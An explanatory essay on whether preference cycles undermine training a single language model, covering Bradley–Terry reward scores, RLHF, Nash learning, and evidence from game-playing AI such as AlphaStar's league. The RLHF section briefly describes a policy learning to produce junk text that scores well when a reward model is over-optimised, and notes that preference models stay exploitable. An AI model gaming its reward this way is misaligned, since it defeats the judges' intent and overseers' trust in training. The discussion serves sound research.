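# Do preferences over AI responses form cycles, and do the cycles defeat training a single model?

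## Preference cycles and how a language model is trained on comparisons

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting text. Its developers then train it further to answer in ways people like, and much of this later training uses comparisons. A judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these picks and train the model to give the kinds of responses that tend to win. The standard method uses the picks to give each response one number, called a reward score, and trains a single model to produce responses with higher scores.

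Preferences over responses can form a cycle. Most judges may prefer response A to response B, B to C, and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Giving each response a single score can't represent such a cycle, because scores always rank the responses from low to high. Developers of game-playing AI have found cycles among strategies and handled them by training against collections of opponents. Researchers disagree about whether language models need a similar method. Some would also use collections of opponents. Others would keep a single model and train it towards the equilibrium of a game in which responses compete to be preferred by the judge. Many people think a single reward score works well enough.

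### Three groups and a circle

Suppose a user asks whether to lease or buy a car, and a model has three possible replies. A is a two-line verdict, B is a page of worked costs, and C is a question about how far the user drives. A large panel of judges compares every pair of replies, and the share who prefer one to the other is recorded in a table called a preference matrix. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) treats each entry as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response to the second. A language model can also stand in for a person as an AI judge, in which case the matrix records that model's choices.

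Now let a third of the panel rank A over B over C, another third B over C over A, and the last third C over A over B. The matrix comes out like this, with each entry giving the share who prefer the row to the column:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| B | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| C | 67% | 33% | 50% |

Two thirds of the panel put A above B, two thirds put B above C, and two thirds put C above A, which makes a majority cycle. Each person has a consistent ranking from best to worst, but a cycle appears when the rankings are combined because each majority consists of a different pair of groups. Felsenthal (2010) gives the same explanation and traces the paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

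A majority cycle can include more than three responses, but if no pair ties, it is enough to look for cycles of three. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three.

A single judge can also produce a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes Condorcet's mechanism as an explanation for inconsistent AI judges. On this account, one model's choices reflect several competing rankings, each coherent, and pooling many of its answers produces cycles that look like incoherence.

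### From picks to a reward score

Developers can't keep the whole matrix. A language model can produce far more responses than anyone could ever compare, so they need a rule that extends to responses no judge has seen. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Under Bradley–Terry, the predicted split between two responses depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means 73 percent prefer the higher-scored response, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent do. The gap r(A) − r(B) equals the log-odds of preferring A to B, which is the natural logarithm of the share for A divided by the share for B.

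If A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, the formula requires A to beat C four to one, or 80 percent of the time. But in the car example, C beats A two to one.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes how developers put the formula to work. They take a language model and attach a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Then they train it on pairs in which a judge chose one response and rejected the other. The loss for each pair is

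−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the rejected one scores higher. The trained network is the reward model.

The next step trains the language model itself. Researchers call that model a policy, meaning a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the model at the start. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, looks for the π that maximizes

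average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π₀. It is zero when the two give identical probabilities, and it grows quickly when π gives high probability to responses that π₀ would hardly ever produce. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates the judges' preferences. If training optimises the reward model's score too hard, the policy learns to produce terrible text that scores well. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters. He calls this penalty the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026.

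Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). A smaller β makes the policy favour higher-scoring responses more strongly. If the starting model produces two responses equally often and their scores are one point apart, the trained policy produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to one, so in practice the policy gives a single answer. Liu and colleagues analyse the limit in which β goes to zero because, they say, developers typically set it small.

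Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption. Lambert lists three methods that developers apply after the initial training on text prediction: RLHF and its relatives, imitation of example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. The last two don't use the assumption, and preference cycles don't affect whether a proof is correct.

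### Two failures that people confuse

One score per response cannot represent a majority cycle, because no ordering of the responses agrees with all the majorities. Any score that put A above B and B above C would also put A above C, but two thirds of the car panel prefer C to A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that Bradley–Terry gives rock, paper and scissors the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair. Training an RLHF policy on equal scores leaves it unchanged.

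The milder failure can occur without a cycle of majorities. Suppose 60 percent of judges prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer A to C. The ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority, but the formula can't fit all three percentages. It multiplies the odds for A over B by the odds for B over C, both 1.5 to one, which gives 2.25 to one for A over C. That corresponds to about 69 percent of judges preferring A to C, not 60.

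Balduzzi and colleagues show that scores can reproduce the matrix if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every triple. Here the sum is 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.41. In the car example, each of the three steps around the cycle contributes 0.69, for a total of 2.08.

They also show how to split any such table into two parts. Each response gets a score equal to the average of its log-odds against everything in the set, counting zero for itself. In the 60 percent example, A scores 0.27, B zero and C −0.27. The differences between these scores are 0.27 for neighbours and 0.54 for A and C. Subtracting them from the actual log-odds leaves about 0.14 in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a small cycle even though the responses have a consistent ranking. This remainder is the cyclic component, the part of the log-odds that no assignment of scores can reproduce. For the car panel,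 the averages are all zero, so the cyclic component is the whole table.

The mathematics for splitting preferences into a ranking part and a cyclic part comes from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). The paper also warns that if some pairs have not been compared, every triangle can look consistent while a cycle of six items remains. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, apply the split to language model responses, giving each response an ordinary score for the ranking part and a separate vector for the cyclic part.

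How much harm does a cyclic component do when there is no majority cycle? Often very little, but not always. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of cases in which the fitted scores get the top two the wrong way round. (Elo is the chess rating system, and it uses the same formula.) Say 55 percent prefer A to B, 55 percent prefer A to C, and 95 percent prefer B to C. A beats everything, narrowly. Here are the best-fitting scores at work on this case and the earlier two, assuming equally many comparisons of each pair:

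| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car panel, judges | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Car panel, fitted scores | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 percent example, judges | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 60 percent example, fitted scores | 57% | 57% | 63% |
| Lopsided example, judges | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| Lopsided example, fitted scores | 39% | 79% | 71% |

In the lopsided example, B gets the highest score because the fit matches each response's average win rate, and B's wide margin over C raises its average to 70 percent, compared with 55 percent for A. RLHF would therefore steer the model towards B, even though most judges prefer A to B.

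Whether this is a mistake depends on which voting rule one favours. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* compares two. The Borda count ranks options by their average success against all the others, and it picks B. The other rule looks for a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, and it picks A. Both rules are defensible. A developer who fits Bradley–Terry scores has more or less chosen Borda, probably without noticing.

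The distinction matters for reading the literature because authors require different things of a score. Liu and colleagues require only that the majority-preferred response get the higher score, so only majority cycles cause trouble, as their theorem on when a reward score exists makes precise. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) requires scores to reproduce the exact percentages, which any cyclic component makes impossible, and observes that practitioners fit the formula whether or not the test holds. It also notes that judgments can pass the test without matching what the judges would choose on reflection, because a set of scores can perfectly fit a systematic bias towards familiar formats or short answers.

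### The preference game

Munos and colleagues propose dropping the score and using the preferences directly. They treat comparison as a game in which two players each submit a response to the same prompt and a judge picks one. Each player tries to maximize the probability that their response is picked. A player may also submit a policy, which draws a response at random according to its probabilities. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Training a model towards this equilibrium is called Nash learning.

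To find the equilibrium for the car panel, suppose the policy produces A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent who always submits C wins two thirds of the time against A, one third against B and half against C, so its overall win rate is 1/2 + (a − b)/6. Similarly, an opponent who always submits A has a win rate of 1/2 + (b − c)/6, and one who always submits B has a win rate of 1/2 + (c − a)/6. If the policy is unbeatable, none of these rates can exceed 1/2, so a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ a, and each probability must be one third. Against this policy, every opponent wins exactly half the time.

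Any policy that departs from an equal mix of A, B and C can be beaten. For example, a policy that produces A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each loses by about 54 to 46 to a policy that always produces C.

A cycle of 51 percent majorities has the same equilibrium as a cycle of 99 percent majorities, but a model that always gives the same answer loses at worst 51 to 49 in the first case and 99 to 1 in the second. Knowing only that a cycle exists is therefore little help in judging how much it matters.

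Cycles can also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give a case with four responses in which the first three form a cycle and the fourth is preferred to them 53, 52 and 51 percent of the time. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium is to produce it every time. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would also rank it first. RLHF therefore reaches the right response even though the scores can't represent the preferences, whereas in the lopsided example it reached the wrong one without any majority cycle.

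Where no Condorcet winner exists, the two approaches can give very different results. If the groups in the car panel held 34, 33 and 33 percent, A would have a tiny lead in average win rate and so get the highest score, and a policy that simply maximizes reward would give A every time. If one person in a hundred then moved from the first group to the second, the same policy would give B every time. The equilibrium for the 34–33–33 panel is 34 percent A, 32 percent B and 34 percent C, and the move would barely change it.

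Munos and colleagues use a similar cycle to make this argument for Nash learning. It is a good argument against RLHF without the penalty. But with the penalty on and β at 0.1, the scores in this example are so close that training would raise A's odds against C by a factor of only about 1.3.

### What "defeats" and "population" can mean

People who say that cycles defeat the training of a single model may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

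1. One score cannot represent the preferences. Any cyclic component is enough to make this true of exact percentages, and a majority cycle makes it true even of the ordering. It is a claim about the reward model, and it leaves open how bad the resulting policy is.
2. No single fixed response is unbeaten. Leaving ties aside, this happens whenever there is no Condorcet winner. One model can still answer it in principle, because a policy can mix its responses as the equilibrium requires.
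3. Self-play does not settle. Self-play means training a policy against its current self or recent copies of itself. On the car panel, a policy that always gives A can improve by switching to C, then to B, then back to A, and so on round. Over a full lap it has spent a third of its time on each, which is the equilibrium, though at no moment was it there. Munos and colleagues note that with conventional methods it is typically the mixture of past policies that converges, so somebody has to store them.
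4. One model cannot serve people who disagree. At the car panel's equilibrium everyone gets their favourite reply a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. This complaint doesn't need a cycle. If 60 percent of users want A and 40 percent want B, one score per response describes the situation perfectly, and the 40 percent still lose out when the model always gives A.

The word "population" is also confusing because researchers use it for three different things. In game-playing AI, it usually means a stored set of different policies that serve as opponents for a new one. Bertrand and colleagues cite the system that learned the strategy game StarCraft II, whose developers had it play against all the earlier players in its league to avoid cycles. In "population-based training", it means many copies of a training run that developers run in parallel to find good settings, such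 as the learning rate. This tuning method has no necessary connection with cycles. Finally, a population can be several finished models offered to users, perhaps with different values or styles. A developer could train a model against many stored opponents and still release only that model.

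## The case for populations from game-playing AI

Because self-play can cycle through the same strategies, many researchers in game-playing AI conclude that an agent needs a varied set of opponents, large enough to cover the main styles of play at its own level. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) set out a theory behind this view in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They worked at DeepMind, whose agents had recently mastered Go and StarCraft II, and wanted to explain why some of those agents had needed elaborate collections of opponents and others hadn't.

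### The spinning top

The argument starts from the claim that people enjoy a game for two reasons. The first is that players improve with practice, so experienced players beat beginners. The second is that there are many styles of play, which counter one another. One chess opening may do well against a second and badly against a third, even though all three do about equally well overall.

Style matters less as players improve, and skill decides most results among the best players. Variety is also low at the very bottom, among strategies that try to lose, because few strategies manage to lose to everybody. If height represents strength and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles, the shape is a spinning top, with a point at the bottom, a bulge in the middle and a narrow tip. Czarnecki and colleagues call games with this shape Games of Skill.

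The shape matters for training because an agent in the bulge has a huge number of rivals that beat it without being better overall. If it learns to beat its latest opponent, it may be no better overall than before. Near the tip there are far fewer such rivals, so a win usually means progress.

There is a proof that ordinary games contain enormous cycles, but the claim that these cycles thin out at higher levels of skill rests on measurements.

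### Why long games contain long cycles

The proof depends on how much information two players can send each other through their moves. A game is *n-bit communicative* if each player can send the other n bits while both a win and a loss are still possible. A player who picks one of four harmless moves has sent two bits.

Now write down any table of wins and losses for 2ⁿ imaginary players (rounded down to a whole number). Theorem 1 of the paper is that the game contains strategies whose results against one another match the table exactly. The proof constructs them:

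1. Number the strategies and write each number in binary, which takes n bits.
2. Have each strategy open with moves that spell out its own number. The definition guarantees that there is room to do this while both players can still win or lose.
3. Each strategy now knows both numbers, so it looks up the result in the table.
4. Both strategies then play towards that result, with the loser helping. If several sequences of moves lead there, they follow the first one in an order fixed in advance, so they can't get in each other's way.

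A table contains a cycle if each strategy beats every lower-numbered one, except that the last loses to the first. The first then beats the last, the last beats the one before it, and so on down to the first, so the cycle includes all 2ⁿ strategies.

Tic-Tac-Toe is 5.58-bit communicative, so it contains strategies matching any table of wins and losses for 47 players. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues split the 19 × 19 board into two halves of 180 points each, leaving the centre empty. Each player fills their own half and encodes a message in the order they place their stones. The 180! possible orders can encode at least 1,000 bits. When only the centre point is left, Black resigns if the table assigns Black a loss and plays there if it assigns a win. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. A ten-minute game of StarCraft allows at least 36,000 bits, since a player can make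 60 tiny, harmless movements a second.

These figures are minimums. Rock-paper-scissors is 0-bit communicative, because a single move settles the game, but it still has a cycle of three strategies. The paper also describes a small guessing game with 161 strategies, where the theorem guarantees a cycle of only four, but the sets of strategies that counter one another contain up to 40.

The result doesn't establish much about training, which depends on the strategies a learner is likely to meet. The proof uses strategies that fill half the board in a secret order and then resign on cue. Nobody plays Go this way, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people are unlikely ever to do so. The theorem also holds for any table of wins and losses, including one with a perfect ranking from best to worst, so the same construction would prove that Go contains a ladder of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies with no cycles.

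### Nash clusters

To measure the width of the top, Czarnecki and colleagues sort a game's strategies into groups they call Nash clusters. They first find the Nash equilibrium of all the strategies, which is the mixture that nothing beats on average. Every strategy with a nonzero share in that mixture goes into the first cluster. They then remove those strategies and repeat the process to form the next cluster, until no strategies remain. If there are several equilibria, they use the most evenly spread one. Earlier clusters contain stronger strategies, and a cluster's size indicates how much cycling there is at that strength.

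A member of a lower cluster can beat a member of a higher one. But if both clusters mix their members as well as possible, the higher cluster at least breaks even.

A toy game has four strategies: rock, paper and scissors, which beat one another in the usual way, and an expert that beats all three. The expert is the first cluster and the other three are the second. An agent that can already play rock, paper or scissors learns nothing from having to beat only one of them, but to beat all three it must learn the expert strategy.

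The paper's main theorem on training uses this idea. Suppose the training population includes every member of some cluster, and a newcomer beats every player in the population. The newcomer then beats any mixture of that cluster's members, including the equilibrium mixture. By construction, no strategy in that cluster or any lower one can beat the equilibrium mixture, so the newcomer must come from a higher cluster. The trainer doesn't need to know which cluster the population covers or keep any weaker opponents.

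A related theorem concerns population size in a simplified game where every strategy in one layer beats every strategy in the layers below. Training is guaranteed to reach the top if the population is as large as the widest layer and each new strategy beats every member. A strategy can't beat itself, so one that beats a population containing a whole layer must come from a higher layer. The theorem doesn't show that training needs a population this large, so a smaller one may also work. Developers can't use the theorem to choose a population size in practice, because measuring the widest layer would require searching the entire game, which would make training unnecessary.

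### The population-size experiment

Czarnecki and colleagues then looked for the spinning top in nine games. Eight were small enough to simulate: Tic-Tac-Toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3 × 3 board, and Go and Quoridor, each on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. The ninth was StarCraft II, for which they used results of matches among about 900 DeepMind agents.

Even Tic-Tac-Toe has around 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, so the researchers had to sample them. For each of the eight small games, they wrote programs that looked between zero and nine moves ahead, with 50 random variants at each depth. They added programs that used a different kind of search and others that tried to lose. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 agents per game, and each pair played twice. All nine games showed the shape, with the largest clusters at middling strength.

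The sampling is a weak point. The researchers don't claim that it covers the strategies evenly, and to fill the bottom of the spinning top, they added strategies designed to lose. They acknowledge the problem more openly for StarCraft, where DeepMind trained each agent to beat the earlier ones. The first agents therefore lost to nearly all the others, so the lower half of the shape reflects how the agents were trained as much as it reflects the game.

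The second part of the experiment tested population size. Training began with the k weakest agents. At each step, the researchers replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. They chose the weakest because real training usually improves in small steps, and under a looser rule the population would have jumped straight to the many strong agents in the sample.

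Under this rule, a population of one in the toy game goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The expert always qualifies, but it is never the weakest. With a population of two, say rock and paper, a second paper qualifies because it beats the rock and ties with the other paper. Scissors then qualifies against two papers, and training repeats the same cycle at half the speed. With rock, paper and scissors all in the population, each of the three has an average result of zero. Only the expert qualifies, so training escapes the cycle once the population reaches the critical size of three.

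The real games behaved in much the same way. Small populations cycled in every game. Larger ones got stronger, then got stuck in a cycle below the best strategies. Above a critical population size, training reached the best strategies in almost all the experiments.

The experiment is good evidence that a large enough population gets a learner out of cycles. It is weaker evidence that real training needs one, because the rule always picks the smallest available improvement. In the toy game, a learner that chose the expert as soon as it qualified would not need a population. A newcomer also only has to beat the population on average, which is a weaker requirement than the theorem's, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly.

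Three artificial games behaved differently. In the first, the Elo game, the odds of winning depend only on the players' ratings, so there are no cycles and a population of one is enough.

In the Disc game, each strategy is a point in a circle and beats any opponent less than half a turn clockwise from it. Training kept circling whatever the population size. Payoffs add up, so a population behaves like a single opponent at the average position of its members. Unless that position is the exact centre, half the circle beats it. No strategy in the Disc game is better overall than the rest, so training has no better strategy to find.

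The third was Blotto, in which each player divides ten units among five fields and tries to hold more fields than the opponent. Its clusters keep growing as play gets stronger. The fields are interchangeable, so a good player has to randomize over every rearrangement of an allocation. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that games people play for fun nearly always unfold move by move, while a Blotto player makes one choice. Whether a judge's comparison of two finished responses is more like Go or Blotto is a separate question. Bertrand and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the spinning-top paper, place real games between fully cyclic and fully transitive ones. In a fully transitive game, a player who beats an opponent also beats everyone that opponent beats.

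### Building a population step by step

The experiment picked its newcomers from a list. In a real game there is no list, and each new strategy has to come out of a training run. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a general recipe for this, which they named policy-space response oracles. An "oracle" here is a training run that returns a policy tuned to do well against given opponents. The recipe has five steps:

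1. Start with one policy, which moves at random.
2. Play the stored policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture of the stored policies, such as its Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning to do as well as it can against opponents drawn from that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the store and go back to step 2.

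Several older methods differ only in the mixture they use. Self-play puts all the weight on the policy currently in training, fictitious play weights all past policies equally, and double oracle uses the equilibrium of the table.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how double oracle works. If the store begins with rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the store, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next policy is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is an equal mix. No strategy beats that mix, so the process stops. By then the store holds every strategy in the game, a worst case that Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge. Double oracle would be useless for a game that needed a mixture of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, but they cite evidence that in many games the equilibrium needs fewer strategies as the game gets longer and more hidden information is revealed.

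The researchers tested the recipe, along with a faster version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel, on a small poker game with a six-card deck. They compared these population methods with a single network that learns the average of its past play, mainly by measuring how much a perfectly prepared opponent could gain against each. The population methods improved faster at first, but the single network ended up harder to exploit. The researchers think this is because the network can adjust its mix of actions at each decision, even late in a hand, whereas a population method picks one complete policy before the hand begins and uses it throughout. However, the population methods won more against a set of fixed opponents.

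The other test was a game of laser tag. Pairs of agents first trained together without a population, and each agent then played an opponent from a separate run. On three maps, the agents lost 34, 63 and 72 percent of the reward they had earned against their usual opponent. With population training, the losses fell to between 5.5 and 15 percent. The agents had lost reward because they had adapted too closely to one opponent, not because of cycles.

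The laser-tag test also bears on whether a developer can train with a population and keep only one policy. The researchers repeated the test using only the last policy in the sequence, and the losses on the three maps were 15, 27 and 12 percent. The full mixture was better on the first two maps and slightly worse on the third, but the single policy kept at least two thirds of the benefit on every map.

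*Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) surveys later research on the method, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) presents a variant in which large language models generate the policies.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known use of an opponent population is AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system. In StarCraft, each player picks one of three races, builds an economy and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent. Scouting is limited, and an army that easily beats one kind of force can lose badly to another. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes training twelve agents together for 44 days. Each agent first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. During training, the system regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as opponents, and by the end this "league" contained almost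 900 players.

Three of the twelve were *main agents*, one for each race. They played 35 percent of their games against the current main agents and 50 percent against frozen players from the whole league. They played the other 15 percent against old main agents they could no longer beat and past players built to exploit them.

Another three were *main exploiters*, which trained only to beat the main agents. Once a main exploiter was winning more than 70 percent of its games against all three main agents, or had run out of time, the system added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to its human-imitating starting point. The remaining six, the *league exploiters*, looked for strategies that would beat the whole league. An exploiter's strategy could rely on a single trick that failed against a prepared opponent, because its purpose was to expose a weakness that the main agents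 would then have to fix.

The main agents played more often against frozen opponents they had trouble beating. Each opponent's chance of selection was proportional to (1 − w)ᵖ, where w is the agent's win rate against it and p is a number the developers set. With p at 1, an opponent the agent beats half the time comes up five times as often as one it beats 90 percent of the time, and one it always beats never comes up. If all opponents were equally likely, the agent would waste most of its games on players it could already beat reliably, and a rare strategy that reliably beat it would hardly affect its average result.

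AlphaStar's final agents rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players on the public game server. But the agents played anonymously, so the result doesn't measure how they would do against someone who played them repeatedly to find a weakness, which is how researchers later beat strong Go programs.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team ran shorter experiments with one race on one map. In this table, a higher Elo rating means a stronger main agent, and the last column gives its win rate against whichever of its own past versions it handled worst, averaged over training:

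| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same, plus main exploiters | 1,693 | not given |
| The same, plus both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | not given |

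Plain self-play did better here than its reputation suggests. Its rating was within 21 points of the mixed method's and far above that of training on past versions alone. But it forgot how to beat some of its earlier versions, and typically lost 54 percent of its games against the one it did worst against. Storing old versions fixed that but barely raised the rating, while the exploiters together added 284 points. That gain may be somewhat overstated, because the opponents used for the ratings included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, and an agent that has trained alongside exploiters is better prepared for them.

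Human data mattered more than any of this. Without it, the agent's rating was 149. The rating rose to 1,540 when the agent first imitated humans, then trained further with penalties for straying from human play and rewards for following openings from human games.

Vinyals and colleagues also counted the cycles in the finished league. Among the players of one race, counting only win rates of 70 percent or more, they found about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors triples that included at least one exploiter and about 200 made up entirely of main agents. The main agents ranked almost perfectly by age, with newer ones beating older ones. A supporter of populations would say the league worked as intended. A sceptic could say that DeepMind created most of the cycles itself by building agents to hunt for lopsided tricks. Both may be right, and we can't separate the two explanations without a matching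 count from a full-length run without exploiters, which doesn't exist.

In either case, the team used the population for training. The team entered the main agent for each race in the public matches, rather than a mixture of league players.

### Cycles among human chess players

Human games provide a check that doesn't depend on how a laboratory generated its agents. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2022) built a table of win rates from more than a billion games on the chess servers Lichess and FICS. It measured cycling by counting rock-paper-scissors triples and by computing Nash clusters, and both measures gave a spinning top, with the most cycling at intermediate skill levels.

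The researchers also ran a version of the population experiment on the chess data. Training needed a fairly large population to converge, and the minimum size was related to how much cycling the data contained, which agrees with the general prediction. Human players also have more trouble raising their ratings at levels with more cycling. This is what one would expect if beating current rivals at those levels often doesn't make a player stronger overall. It is only a correlation, however, and the researchers leave following individual players from their first games to later work.

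The table had gaps because some kinds of players had never met. The researchers filled them using the Elo formula. They list this as a limitation because Lichess uses a slightly different rating formula. The Elo formula also can't produce a cycle, so any triple made up only of filled-in entries could not form one.

Chess isn't the only case. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites earlier work that found cycles among Go programs too.

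### Starting near the tip

Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, yet Bertrand and colleagues note that programs trained by self-play easily beat humans at Go, chess and shogi. Czarnecki and colleagues explain that the longest cycles join weak strategies, so an agent that starts out strong never encounters them. This limits their own case for populations, because the stronger an agent is at the start, the fewer styles its opponents need to cover.

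An agent can start out strong by looking ahead before it moves, using a network whose design suits the game, or beginning by imitating good human players. Czarnecki and colleagues illustrate this with Tic-Tac-Toe, using every strategy of a given kind rather than a sample. When they applied Theorem 1 only to players that search a certain number of moves ahead, the guaranteed cycle length fell rapidly as the search got deeper. It fell again when they restricted players to sensible first moves. They conclude that the better the starting agent, the simpler the multi-agent training can be. AlphaStar's results fit this only in part, because the exploiters still added a good deal of strength even though most of it came from human data.

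The theory also assumes that each strategy always makes the same move in the same position. Such a player can't choose rock a third of the time, so when the equilibrium is a mixture, it takes several players to produce it. Czarnecki and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that game-playing networks become almost deterministic as they train, and they leave strategies that randomize their moves to future research.

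## The case that a single reward score cannot represent people's preferences

A language model can randomize, unlike the players in the spinning-top theory. The car panel's equilibrium requires only that replies A, B and C each be given a third of the time, which one model could do. Many researchers who worry about preference cycles therefore propose a new target for training a single model instead of a population of models.

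The case against the reward score begins with the claim that preferences often cycle. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes both pooled human judgments and AI judges as "routinely intransitive", meaning that their preferences often go round in circles. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, object that the Bradley–Terry model does not capture how complicated a population's preferences are. How often cycles occur is an empirical question. The theoretical case rests mostly on Munos and colleagues, who supply the training target, and on Liu and colleagues, who try to prove that cycles are close to unavoidable.

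### The Nash learning objective

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. They suggest starting with a language model prompted to choose between two responses, then training it further on human comparisons.

Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a response from policy π beats a response from policy π′, averaged over prompts and over the responses each policy might draw. Nash learning looks for

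π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

The formula takes each candidate π's win rate against the opponent π′ that does best against it, and selects the π for which this rate is highest. On the car panel, a policy that always gives A gets 33 percent, because an opponent can always give C. The equal mix gets 50 percent, and no policy can do better, since an opponent can always copy it and tie. One player's win is the other's loss, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies, and two players who both use π* are at a Nash equilibrium.

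As in RLHF, developers usually want the policy to stay near its starting point π₀. Munos and colleagues therefore subtract β × KL(π ‖ π₀) from the first player's payoff and add the opponent's matching penalty to it. These terms give the game exactly one equilibrium.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that a preference model built from the difference of two scores is the same as the reward model in RLHF, so nothing is lost by moving from scores to preferences. But the paper objects to using an equilibrium as the training target. An equilibrium protects against the worst possible opponent, which makes it more pessimistic than maximizing a reward. It isn't clear that a language model needs this protection, since a chatbot's user isn't looking for the one reply that beats the reply they were shown.

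### What a preference model adds

Unlike a single reward score, a preference model can represent a cycle. Munos and colleagues also argue that maximizing the score can be the wrong goal even when Bradley–Terry fits perfectly, because the policy with the highest average score may not have the highest win rate. Suppose one policy always gives a response that scores 0. Another gives a response scoring 10 three times in ten and a response scoring −2 the rest of the time. The second policy has the higher average, 1.6, but it loses 62 percent of its contests with the first. An unconstrained policy would give the 10 every time, but the difference matters for a real model because it has limited capacity and is penalized for moving too far from a reference policy.

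Their more practical argument is that the best-fitting scores can depend on which responses people happened to compare in the training data. In the lopsided example from earlier, 55 percent prefer A to B, 55 percent prefer A to C, and 95 percent prefer B to C. If the three responses appear equally often, B gets the highest score. If C appears less than a quarter as often as each of the others, A gets the highest score, though nobody has changed their mind. A preference model with enough data would give 55, 55 and 95 percent in both cases.

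Developers often train in rounds, collecting new comparisons on the latest model's responses, so each round changes the mix of responses being compared. Munos and colleagues expect that developers would have to relearn a reward model completely at each round, but could keep a preference model and add to it. They concede that with limited data a preference model will also be worse on responses it has rarely seen. The advantage also depends on preferences having a cyclic component. If Bradley–Terry held exactly, the fitted gaps between scores would be the same for any mix.

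Munos and colleagues also hope that a policy trained on preferences will be less able to exploit flaws in the judge. This looks doubtful, because *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* cites evidence that general preference models remain vulnerable to such exploitation.

### When a score exists

Liu and colleagues prove, in a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, that a reward score exists if and only if there is no majority cycle. As before, the score only has to put the majority's choice in each pair higher. They assume that each labeler has a strict ranking of the responses and that the vote on a pair is never tied.

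A cycle plainly rules out a score. The other direction takes a short construction:

1. Put the responses in a line so that each one beats the next. To add a response, place it just in front of the first one in the line that it beats, or at the end if it beats none. The response now ahead of it must beat it, so the line stays intact.
2. Suppose some response further back beats one nearer the front. The line leads from the front one to the back one by a chain of wins, and this extra win closes the chain into a cycle.
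3. If there are no cycles, this can't happen, so every response beats everything behind it. Number the responses from the back of the line, and the numbers are the scores.

Any cycle of more than three responses contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If B beats D, then A, B and D form a cycle. If D beats B, then B, C and D do. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

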